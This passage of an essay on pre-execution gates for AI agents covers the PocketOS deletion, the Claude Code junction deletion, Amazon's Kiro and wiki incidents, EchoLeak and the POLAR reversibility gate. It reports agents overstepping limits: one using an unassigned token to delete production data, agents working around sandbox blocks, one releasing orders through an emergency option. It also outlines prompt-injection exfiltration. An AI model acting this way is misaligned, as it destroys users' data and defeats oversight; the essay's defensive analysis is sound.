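A gate would also have had to look up whether the deletion was reversible, and it could easily have got the answer wrong. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Another customer had discovered this difference eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window in the volumes documentation applied only to the website, and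 that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent. A gate that relied on the volumes documentation would have classed the PocketOS command as reversible.

The simplest check that would have prevented the deletion is to hold every call that contains `volumeDelete` until a person approves it, which requires no lookup. Few developers delete volumes often, so the check would seldom interrupt anyone. Suppose each review costs $5, the reviewer catches half of the harmful deletions, and a harmful deletion costs $50,000. Under the rule *rpL* > *c*, review is worth its cost if more than one deletion in 5,000 is harmful.

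The check's weakness is that it can miss harmful actions. A reviewer who sees only an ID might also assume that the agent is cleaning up staging. Crane suggests that the person should have to type the volume's name, which would at least make them find out which volume it is. The check also works only if the gate is set up to recognize the word used for the operation, and another hosting company might call the same operation "destroy" or "purge".

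Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The delay applies whether or not anyone recognizes the request as bad, so a similar mistake should now cause an outage but not the loss of the customer's data. A gate that accounts for this change could reasonably place the same command in a lower risk tier, though not the lowest, because the outage would still have disrupted the rental firms' business that Saturday.

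### Where the credential came from

*Credential provenance* is where an agent got a password, key or token, and whether anyone gave it to the agent for the task. At PocketOS, Railway's servers treated the agent's request as legitimate because the token worked. But nobody had authorized the agent to use that token, which was enough to justify stopping the command, whatever the volume contained.

A stolen token looks the same as an assigned one in the call, so a gate needs other information to determine where the token came from. It can compare the token with a list of credentials the operator assigned to the task, or search the session for the step where the agent first read the token. Either check would work for any hosting company and wouldn't need a list of dangerous words.

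A gate can also act earlier, when the agent tries to read a credential. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents on repair tasks, labels a request as unsafe if it targets a known credential store, such as a private key or the file `.aws/credentials`, whether or not the read succeeds. The rule excludes files that only list public account information. It follows the principle of least privilege, by which a program should have only the access its task requires. But the rule covers only places where credentials are usually kept. The PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the task, and if that was an ordinary project file, the rule would have missed it. Claude Code's auto mode has its own rules for credentials that an agent finds by searching.

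Provenance checks can produce both false positives and false negatives. Many projects keep their keys in a settings file that the agent is supposed to read, so a gate that held every call using a key from a file would block a lot of ordinary work. A provenance check would have missed the deletion if the agent had used a command-line program that was already logged in. Such a program supplies its own credential, so no token would have appeared in the command or in anything the agent had read.

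### 48,000 files behind Windows junctions

Checking a command's arguments works only if they reveal what the command will do. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since removed the post. The press reports all rely on that post, so the details come from one person's account.

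The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyzes stock-option prices, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The agent was to copy the files it needed, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project, and it wrote a script to delete that copy first.

The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 *junctions*. A junction looks like a folder in Windows but points to another folder elsewhere on the disk, in this case in the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, gives the clearest account of the fault. The agent had written the script in Python with a guard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer. A junction is not a symbolic link, so the script followed the junctions and deleted the contents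 of the folders they pointed to.

It removed 55,550 files, including the stored history in the project's local Git repository. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore their contents. A copy of the repository on another machine would have limited the damage.

The checks that would have caught the PocketOS command would have worked poorly here. The agent used no stray credential. Deleting the old test copy was part of the job, so a gate that compared the action with the request would have found a match. The script contained a safety measure, which might have reassured a reviewer. The same script would have deleted only the test copy if the 614 junctions had been ordinary folders.

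A gate could have detected the danger only by checking the disk. It could have listed every file the script was going to delete, found each file's actual location, and held the action if any were outside the test copy. This takes more work than reading a command, but a computer can do it quickly, and here it would have produced 48,218 warnings.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has had a similar fault. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model tried to point `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A command to delete `$HOME` can be harmless or disastrous depending on the variable's current value, which the command doesn't show. Sottiaux adds that these deletions mostly occurred when users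 had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review.

### How often agents run into limits

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how coding agents behave as a sandbox's restrictions tighten. They gave 12 combinations of model and agent software the same 89 programming tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent full control of its machine, the second removed administrator rights, and the third and strictest also limited the network to an approved list of sites and made most of the file system read-only. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so a blocked action looked like an ordinary error.

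Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 attempts with complete records, about a third, included at least one blocked action. The benchmark doesn't measure rule violations, and a blocked action isn't necessarily one. An agent that tried to download a software package from an unlisted site counted as blocked, even though it had no way of knowing that the site was off limits. Network blocks were the most common, affecting 500 attempts, compared with 283 for administrator rights and 158 for files.

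The agents' response to the blocks is closer to what happened at PocketOS. They mostly kept going. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, 2.4% of attempts ended early with no restrictions and 2.7% did under the strictest policy. Attempts that hit a network block hit 10.5 of them on average. For two tasks, Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by one agent and traced 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't download it. Inside a sandbox, this is usually just persistence, but the PocketOS agent got around a credential mismatch by using somebody else's token.

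An agent may keep trying after one of its actions is blocked. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures rule violations by persistent agents, describes a run in which a tool rejected the agent's improper step and the agent then released 14 orders through an emergency option. This run is one of a few examples chosen to illustrate unusual violations, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The strictest policy in *Permission Denied* would have affected the two deletions differently. A Windows version that allowed changes only inside the test copy would have protected the live project, whichever route the script took to it. The PocketOS agent could still have found its token, because the policy leaves files readable. The policy's list of allowed network destinations would have blocked the request to Railway if Railway wasn't on it, but a company that hosts its product on Railway would have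 good reason to include it.

These restrictions also lowered the average success rate on the solvable tasks from 72.5% to 65.1%. Across all 89 tasks, they raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevent, so an operator still has to estimate that.

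## A configuration change by Amazon's Kiro agent in December 2025

Four months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent at Amazon reportedly also tried to fix a problem by deleting something in production. The agent was changing a cloud service's *configuration*, the settings that determine which servers, databases and permissions the service has.

### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes its report. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let the coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper about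 at least two production outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputed this in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers inquired about it. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

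The post calls the claim of a second outage at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which division the event belonged to.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon doesn't deny that the engineer was using Kiro. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) objects that Cost Explorer went down for all of mainland China, while AWS says the outage was in one of its two regions there. Both claims would be true if one region runs the service for all of mainland China.

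Amazon's comparison with other developer tools is right about permissions, since anyone with that engineer's access could have deleted the same environment, but it doesn't show that they would have been as likely to do so. An agent selects its commands during the task, so it may delete something the engineer hadn't considered deleting, whereas a script deletes what its author told it to delete. Amazon's statement includes no error rates for agents or for people. Even if the rates are equal, there will be more mistakes if agents lead engineers to make more changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro.

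### The missing second approval

The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers normally need a second person's approval for changes like these. It also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second approval. Amazon's remark about unexpectedly broad permissions is consistent with this account.

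Kiro's own authorization requests go to the engineer running the agent, whereas peer review is done by someone who didn't start the task. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* merges these two checks and describes Kiro itself as needing two approvals. Neither Amazon nor the press reports establish whether the engineer was asked to authorize the deletion and missed the danger, or had set Kiro not to request authorization, so that nobody reviewed the deletion.

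Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This fits its explanation of simple user error reasonably well, since a second reviewer can catch an engineer's bad deletion as well as an agent's, though The Decoder argues that the two don't fit well together. The change also suggests that before December, a broad enough role could bypass the normal rule.

### The steps behind a declarative change

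A second approval helps only if the reviewer can see what the change will do. This is hard with *declarative* configuration, in which a file describes the desired end state and a tool works out the steps to reach it. If an agent deletes and recreates an environment, the new one may have exactly the same settings as the old one, so a reviewer who compared only the settings would miss the interruption to customers' service in between.

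Terraform, a widely used declarative tool, lets a gate inspect the steps before they run. It compares the files with its record of what exists and produces a *plan*, which it can export as JSON, a text format that other software can read. The plan lists an action for each *resource*, such as a server, a database or a firewall rule. Terraform doesn't rate the risk of these actions, but an operator could start with treatments like those in the last column.

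| Action | In the JSON plan | Example | Starting treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | `no-op` | A server already matches its file | Release |
| **Create** | `create` | A new test server | Release, unless it grants access or is expensive |
| **Update in place** | `update` | A new label on a server | Decide by the setting that changes |
| **Replace** | `delete` and `create` | A server moves to another data center | Review |
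| **Destroy** | `delete` | An old database goes away | Review, and block if it holds the only copy of the data |

CloudFormation, AWS's own declarative tool, has a similar preview that marks which changes require replacing a resource. Quinn writes that Kiro's deletion went through CloudFormation, though he gives no source. If he is right, the engineer could have previewed the change before running it.

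The gate should approve a saved plan and then have Terraform run that same plan. If someone approves the edited file and runs Terraform later, Terraform calculates a new plan, which may contain different steps.

### One edited line and an empty database

Suppose a security scan finds that a hotel's booking database is unencrypted, and the hotel's developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent changes one line in the Terraform file, from `storage_encrypted = false` to `storage_encrypted = true`. The diff looks like an obvious improvement, and a busy reviewer would probably approve it.

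But the database runs on RDS, AWS's database service, which lets customers turn on this encryption only when they create a database. Terraform therefore plans a replacement. In shortened form, the JSON entry looks like this:

```
"address": "aws_db_instance.bookings",
"action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update",
"change": {
  "actions": ["delete", "create"],
  "before": {"storage_encrypted": false, "skip_final_snapshot": true},
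  "after": {"storage_encrypted": true, "skip_final_snapshot": true},
  "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
}
```

If Terraform runs this plan, it deletes the database that holds all the hotel's bookings and creates an empty, encrypted one. The booking site is down until the new database is ready, and then it connects to a database with no tables.

A simple program can detect this danger. It looks for `delete` among the actions, checks whether that type of resource stores data, and reads `replace_paths` to find the setting that forces the replacement. It can also check the protections on the old database. Here `skip_final_snapshot` is true, so RDS won't make a last copy before the deletion. Terraform's default settings also delete the automatic backups with the database, so the hotel would have only copies someone had made separately. If `deletion_protection` had been on, AWS would have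 blocked the deletion.

The developer can reach the same end state more safely by copying the database, encrypting the copy, creating a new database from it and switching the booking site to the new database. The site has to stop taking bookings during the move, or it will lose those made after the copy. Both methods produce the encrypted database the user asked for, so a gate that compared only the result with the request would treat them alike.

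Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would delete a resource that has it. However, the setting is in the same file that the agent edits. If the agent removes the database's whole entry, it removes the protection too, and Terraform then plans to destroy the database. A gate should therefore keep its own list of resources whose deletion needs approval, somewhere the agent can't change it.

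### What the plan leaves out

A plan contains settings but not live traffic, so the entry for the booking database would look the same if nobody had used the database since spring. The gate can get traffic data from the monitoring system, for example by counting the connections over the past week. A count of zero suggests that the database is unused but doesn't prove it, since an accounting job might connect only at the end of each month.

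The plan may also omit services that depend on the database. Terraform records a dependency when one resource in its files refers to another. If the hotel's finance team has typed the database's address into its own reporting software, the plan doesn't show that connection. Terraform manages the database but not the bookings inside it, so the plan looks the same whether the database holds ten test bookings or ten years of real ones. It also doesn't show whether a recent backup works.

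A plan also does not estimate how long its steps will take. A reviewer with a perfect list of the resources in the Cost Explorer environment still could not have known from it that customers would be without Cost Explorer for 13 hours. An operator could estimate this by timing the rebuild of a test copy, though a copy with little data may be much faster to rebuild.

These gaps all concern the size of the loss, *L* in the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile. The plan is much better evidence of what will happen to a resource than of how much that resource matters. A company can supply some of the missing information by labeling its resources in advance, for example as "production" or "customer data", and having the gate read those labels from the plan. The gate should treat an unlabeled database as important until someone checks it.

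### Small updates with late effects

An update in place can be more dangerous than a replacement. Suppose an agent can't connect to a server and changes the firewall rule to accept connections from any address on the internet. The plan lists the change as an `update`, and nothing stops working. The harm comes later, if an attacker finds the opening. The operator can close it in seconds but can't retrieve any data the attacker has copied.

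Changes to permissions also alter what later actions can do. If an agent gives itself the right to delete databases, a gate that evaluates each change alone may release the permission change because it deletes nothing. The gate should rate such a change by the most harmful action it makes possible. The same applies to the `create` action, which can add an administrator account.

Turning off logging does no direct damage either, but it makes later damage harder to find. The operator may not discover an intrusion for weeks, and may then be unable to work out which records the intruder read. This risk remains even when the change has an innocent reason, such as saving on storage. Permission and logging changes therefore deserve review even when the plan deletes nothing.

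Unless the operator requests otherwise, RDS delays certain changes, such as moving a database to a different size of server, until a weekly maintenance window. Terraform can therefore report success on Tuesday for a change that restarts the database on Sunday, when the engineer who approved it is off work. A gate can read the relevant setting, `apply_immediately`, from the plan and show the reviewer when the change is due.

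### Staged rollout and rollback

Operators often limit configuration risk with a *staged rollout*, in which they apply a change to one part of a system, wait, and continue if nothing breaks. Suppose a faulty change would cost $10,000 in each of 39 regions. If the fault appears in the first region during the wait, the loss is $10,000 instead of $390,000. A staged change could therefore reasonably go in a lower risk tier than the same change applied everywhere at once.

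This works only if the system has parts that the operator can change separately. The hotel has one booking database, so replacing it affects every guest at once. The operator must also wait longer than any delay before the change takes effect. If a change made on Tuesday takes effect only when the system restarts on Sunday, two days without problems don't show whether the restart will cause any.

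*Rollback*, or returning to the earlier configuration, does not recover the deleted data and can delete more. If the hotel's developer notices the empty database and changes `storage_encrypted` back to `false`, Terraform plans a second replacement, which deletes the encrypted database, including any bookings made since the first replacement, and creates another empty one.

An ordinary update can delete backups in the same way. Setting an RDS database's backup retention to zero days turns off automatic backups and deletes the existing ones. Changing it back to thirty starts a new series but doesn't recover the old backups. A gate therefore needs to check separately whether the settings and the data are recoverable. Neither account of the Kiro outage mentions lost data, so the main damage seems to have been the interruption.

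### Should an agent inherit its operator's permissions?

At AWS, the agent had the engineer's permissions because it was acting for the engineer. This arrangement is easy to set up and avoids giving an agent a powerful shared account that any user could exploit. AWS explains on its security blog that customers wanted agents to work with their existing permissions, without a separate scheme for AI. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes a method in which the agent passes the user's authorization to each service it calls. A salesperson's agent then gets only the records that the salesperson may see, even if an attacker uses prompt injection to make it request others.

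Inheriting a person's permissions works less well for actions that change things, because companies often give people broad permissions and rely on their judgment. An engineer may be allowed to delete a production environment in a rare emergency, but an agent with the same permission may do it during routine work because deletion looks like the quickest fix. Some engineers have too much access even without an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not".

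An agent's permissions also don't show what the user wanted. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a developer describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to grant the access directly instead of filing a request. The developer's remedy is to have the user confirm one specific request, so that the confirmation doesn't give the agent general power to change access.

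Sharing a role can also make it hard to tell who acted. AWS puts roles shared by agents and people at the lowest of its maturity levels for agent permissions, partly because the logs don't clearly separate their actions. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart on an engineer's laptop. Coding agents usually leave identifying information, such as a session number, when they launch a tool, and a company can add it to its cloud logs. This relies on the agent not hiding its identity, so it is more useful for investigating mistakes than for stopping attacks.

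AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, proposed a more careful rule in November 2026, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). He wrote that an agent should *at most* inherit the permissions of the employee it works for, and that he expected many jobs to need less. In the hotel example, the developer may delete databases, but the agent only needs to read the configuration, copy the database and create a new one. If the agent's role excludes deletion, AWS blocks the first step of the faulty plan and the bookings are not lost.

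Narrower permissions need not interrupt an agent often. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of tool calls by an agent on the Kiro team only read information. A gate that held only the remaining calls would stop about 31 in every 1,000. But that agent diagnoses incidents, and an agent that edits configuration would make more changes. Reading can also cause harm, as the bulk export showed.

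In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that can set more specific limits than a role can. It checks each tool call against rules that the agent can't change, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Before adopting a rule, a team can see which of its recorded calls the rule would have blocked. This helps estimate false positives but is a weaker test for false negatives, because the recorded calls may not include a disastrous one.

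KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) cautions that a consistently enforced rule can still be wrong. A gate also has to read the saved plan before it can apply a rule against deletion, because the call `terraform apply tfplan` looks the same whether the plan adds a label to a server or deletes the hotel's bookings.

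## Retrieval assistants whose answers lead to actions

A retrieval assistant answers questions from a collection of documents, such as a company's internal wiki. It usually can't delete a volume or run `terraform apply`, so operators tend to call it read-only. That describes its tools accurately, but an engineer who follows a wrong answer can cause the same outage as an agent that runs a wrong command. The engineer often has much broader permissions than the assistant.

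### From documents to an answer

Most of these assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*. Software divides the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software searches for the few passages that match it best and puts them into the prompt with the question. The model generates an answer from this text, often with links to the documents.

Each step has a weakness. The search ranks passages mainly by how well they match the question, so a detailed page from 2021 may rank above a two-line correction from last month. The model may combine two passages into a claim that neither supports. The collection may contain text written by outsiders. According to United Nations University, Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. Anyone with an employee's email address can therefore add text to its collection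 by sending an email.

A gate that inspects the assistant's tool calls detects only a search, which changes nothing. The change comes when a person acts on the answer, as customers do when they rely on a chatbot's promises. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a chief financial officer asks an assistant to research cloud vendors, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract with the vendor the assistant recommends. The assistant had been manipulated through a "Summarize with AI" button that the officer clicked on a blog post weeks earlier.

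### Outdated advice at Amazon

On March 10, 2026, Amazon's retail technology teams met to discuss a series of outages on its shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, summarizes reporting by the Financial Times, which counted four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them, on March 5, kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The second left this out, which may have been to correct a mistake or to remove an embarrassing admission. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* adds that, according to the newspaper, the contributing factors included AI tools "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

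Amazon disputed the reporting in a statement on its website, as it had with the Kiro outage. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon calls this a user error and says its systems let it have a broader impact than it should have had. Amazon didn't name the tool or describe the advice. Roytburg quotes the same sentence with "an agent" in place of "an AI tool", so Amazon may have reworded it, but in both versions it was the engineer who followed the advice.

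NDTV relays Business Insider's reporting on internal documents about two Amazon incidents. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. This was probably the incident with the outdated wiki, since Amazon acknowledges only one that involved AI tools, but neither source makes the connection. In the March 5 outage, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than fifty times as many. That outage followed a production change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, and skipping that process seems to have caused the larger loss.

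Amazon also claims that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI". The claim has some merit, because an engineer who read the same wiki page directly could have made the same mistake. But a wiki page often shows when someone last edited it, and an assistant's answer may leave that out. Amazon itself also says that the advice was part of what went wrong. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocks the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. The distinction matters little for estimating risk, because a wrong change to the checkout page loses the same orders whether an engineer or an AI agent makes it.

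Amazon and the press also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. Business Insider reported a different rule, which requires two people to review every change to about 335 critical systems for a 90-day period. Both Amazon's denial and this report could be accurate, because the two-person rule applies to all changes to those systems, whether or not they are AI-assisted.

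The rule for critical systems would also work better as a gate in a case like this one, because it applies whether or not the engineer mentions using an assistant. If an engineer reads an answer and types the change by hand, the diff shows no sign of AI, so a rule for AI-assisted changes depends on the engineer mentioning it. The drawback of the rule for critical systems is that it also slows low-risk changes made without AI, such as correcting a typo on the checkout page.

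### EchoLeak and content that loads by itself

The misleading page at Amazon was out of date. In EchoLeak, the attack described earlier in which an image in Copilot's answer leaked internal data, an outsider deliberately wrote the misleading text. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products.

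GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies it as a failure to neutralize output that another component will use. This is a helpful way to think about a retrieval assistant's answers. The data would have leaked even if the employee had ignored the answer, because the chat window acted on it first.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both rated the attack as easy to carry out, with no account or click needed, and the loss of confidentiality as high. Only Microsoft's score also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk that an attacker could alter data. A company that reserves its fastest response for scores above 9 would therefore have used it for this flaw only if it relied on Microsoft's score.

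Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The repair took about five months, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. The public announcement followed on June 11. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, which agrees with Microsoft's account, though victims might not have noticed an attack. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that Copilot hid the source of the instructions from the user.

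Microsoft (2025) describes several layers of defense against such attacks. The company marks untrusted text, tries to detect injected instructions, and uses fixed rules to block known ways of leaking data. These rules work even after the model has followed a hidden instruction, but they cover only the routes that somebody thought of. EchoLeak used one that Microsoft's block on images had missed. A year later, researchers at the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a different chain of flaws in Copilot's search. According to The Next Web, it could have exposed emails and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

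A stricter rule would stop the chat window from automatically loading any address that the model generated. This would have blocked EchoLeak's image whatever site it used. The window could still show pictures stored in the company's own documents, as long as ordinary software, not the model, chose the address. Users would lose some charts and previews, which seems acceptable for an assistant that can read everyone's email. A link could still leak data if the user clicked it, so the gate would need to check links as well.

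### What to check in an answer

An answer that gives an instruction, such as "restart the server", leads to action more directly than one that gives information, such as "this server handles refunds". The distinction is useful for a first sorting but easy to overrate, because information alone can also lead someone to act. For example, someone looking for servers to shut down may delete one after reading that it is unused.

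The possible harm depends on who will act on the answer and what privileges they have. A trainee who can't log in to a server can do little with a bad command, while an administrator who runs it could erase the disk. A gate can look up the user's role, but it usually has to infer the user's plans from the conversation. If the answer goes to another agent, the gate should rate it by the most harmful thing that agent's tools can do with it, because the agent may act before a person reads the answer.

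How much a source's age matters depends on what it describes. A page about the company's founding may still be correct after ten years, but a page about a server can become wrong as soon as someone reconfigures it. A gate could therefore compare the date of the page's last edit with the date of the server's last configuration change, instead of applying one age cutoff to every document. The evidence here that age predicts harm is limited to one incident and Amazon's short account of it, but the comparison takes little work if the company keeps both dates.

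A document's authority is separate from its age. A guide by the team that runs the server deserves more trust than notes by an employee who has since left, and an email from an unknown sender deserves no trust as a source of instructions, however recent it is.

The gate should also check that the retrieved passages contain what the answer claims. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that its wiki may not have stated the advice outright. The gate needs both this check and a check of the page's age, because an assistant can accurately repeat an outdated page or misread a recent one.

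Links and images need a separate check because their risk doesn't depend on the subject of the answer. For example, a reply about the cafeteria menu can leak a contract if it includes an image whose address sends the contract's text to an outside server.

### Three answers about one server

Suppose an online shop has a server called `orders-2`. The engineer on duty, who has administrator rights, asks a retrieval assistant what the server does, how to restart it, and how to free space on its full disk.

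| | Purpose | Restart procedure | Command to paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | It sends paid orders to the warehouse | Stop the order service, then start it again | `rm -rf /srv/orders/queue/*` |
| **Informs or instructs** | Informs | Instructs | Instructs, and is ready to run |
| **Source** | Wiki page from 2023 | Operations team's guide, updated last month | The same wiki page from 2023 |
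| **Support** | The page states it | The guide contains both steps, but also an earlier one | The page calls the files temporary but doesn't recommend deleting them |
| **Likely harm if wrong** | Some confusion | Several minutes of failed orders | Permanent loss of orders |
| **Release decision** | Release with the page's date | Block, and show the guide itself | Hold for the team that runs the server |

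The gate can release the first answer even though its source is three years old, because the engineer is unlikely to break anything by knowing it. The decision would be different if the engineer were choosing servers to delete and the page described `orders-2` as a spare. If the answer included a diagram from an address that the model had generated, the gate should remove the diagram but could still release the text.

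The assistant's restart procedure comes from a good source but dangerously omits the guide's first step, which is to move customers to another server. A program that looked up each sentence of the answer in the guide would find both remaining steps there and approve them. To catch the omission, a gate would have to compare the whole procedure with the original. Displaying the guide's own text is simpler, since a three-step procedure doesn't need a summary.

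In 2023 the queue folder contained temporary files. The team now keeps orders there until the warehouse accepts them, so the command would delete orders that customers have paid for. The gate could detect that someone reconfigured the server after the page was last edited. It could also detect `rm -rf` in the text of the answer, as a gate on a coding agent would in a tool call.

Holding the command can also do harm, because the shop may stop taking orders while the disk is full. In the meantime, the assistant could offer `ls -lt /srv/orders/queue`, which lists the files with the newest first and changes nothing. If the gate only blocks the command, the engineer may find the same outdated page on the wiki and write the same command without help. It would be more useful to also warn the engineer that the page is older than the server's current configuration.

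### Whether people check before they act

The engineer is the last safeguard for all three answers, so the risk depends partly on how often engineers check an answer before using it. A July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly offers indirect evidence. Nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers, according to Fortune (2026). The senior engineers also shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code. They may spend more time on repairs because they notice more errors or because they have more code to repair.

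Neither figure measures how often people check advice before acting on it. The survey was about fixing code output, which can happen after the damage is done, and code usually goes through tests and review. An engineer may copy a restart procedure straight from the chat window to the server. An operator could collect better evidence from its own logs by counting how often engineers open the cited document before running a command from an answer.

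Such a count would still overstate the protection, because a reader can open a document without noticing the error. If engineers check 40% of the commands they paste and catch half of the harmful ones they check, their catch rate, *r* in the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile, is only 20%.

The kind of check matters as well. The engineer could find the missing step in the restart procedure by opening the operations team's guide. But opening the wiki page from 2023 would only seem to confirm that the queue folder contains temporary files. The engineer would have to look in the folder itself to discover that it now holds paid orders.

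## Testing whether a support agent's action can be undone

A customer support agent usually changes the customer's records itself, for example by canceling a booking or issuing a refund, whereas an engineer who reads a retrieval assistant's answer can still decide not to act on it. If a gate could work out beforehand how to undo each of the support agent's changes, it could release those that are easy to undo and stop the others. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR* and tested it on simulated customers.

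### The simulated customers of τ²-bench

The customers come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer who wants something, such as a refund for a canceled trip. The agent has a written company policy, tools that read a database, and six or seven tools that change it. The airline domain has 50 tasks and the retail domain has 115, both carried over from the earlier *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The telecom domain has 114 tasks in which the customer also has tools, and the agent may have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

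*PolicyGuide* (2026) sorts the tasks into those where the agent must refuse because the request breaks the policy, and those where it must make the right change. In airline and retail, success depends mainly on whether the final database matches the expected one and whether the agent told the customer the required facts. In telecom, it depends on conditions such as whether the phone has service at the end. The *task reward* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an average reward of 0.40 means the agent succeeded in 40% of runs.

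The simulated customers also make mistakes. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, reviewers found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, and 13% had an error that made the task impossible. Kang and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as the customer, so their scores are best compared with one another, not with scores reported elsewhere.

### How POLAR scores an undo sequence

Before the agent runs, a person annotates each tool that changes records, describing how to undo its changes. POLAR has five kinds of annotation, which Kang and colleagues call relations. In the table, *w* is the annotator's confidence in the annotation, up to 1, and *loss* is a number from 0 to just under 1 that depends on the type of loss remaining after the undo.

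| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact inverse** | Another tool restores the old value | *w* |
| **Inverse within a bound** | The agent can remove a bag until check-in opens | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| **Compensation with a loss** | The agent can cancel a booking for a fee | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| **Irreversible consumption** | The action uses up a single-use certificate | 0 |
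| **External side effect** | The action sends an email | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more changes, POLAR reads the current database and works backward from the last change, looking for a call that would undo each one. The undo sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. If POLAR can't find a complete sequence, or if the score is below 0.80, it vetoes the proposal and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal. This decision doesn't use a language model, so an operator can trace each veto to a particular annotation.

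Suppose a travel agent proposes to move a customer from seat 12A to 14C, add a suitcase and book a hotel room. The undo sequence runs in reverse:

1. Cancel the room for a fee. With *w* = 0.95 and *loss* = 0.10, this scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
2. Remove the suitcase. Check-in hasn't opened, so this scores 0.99.
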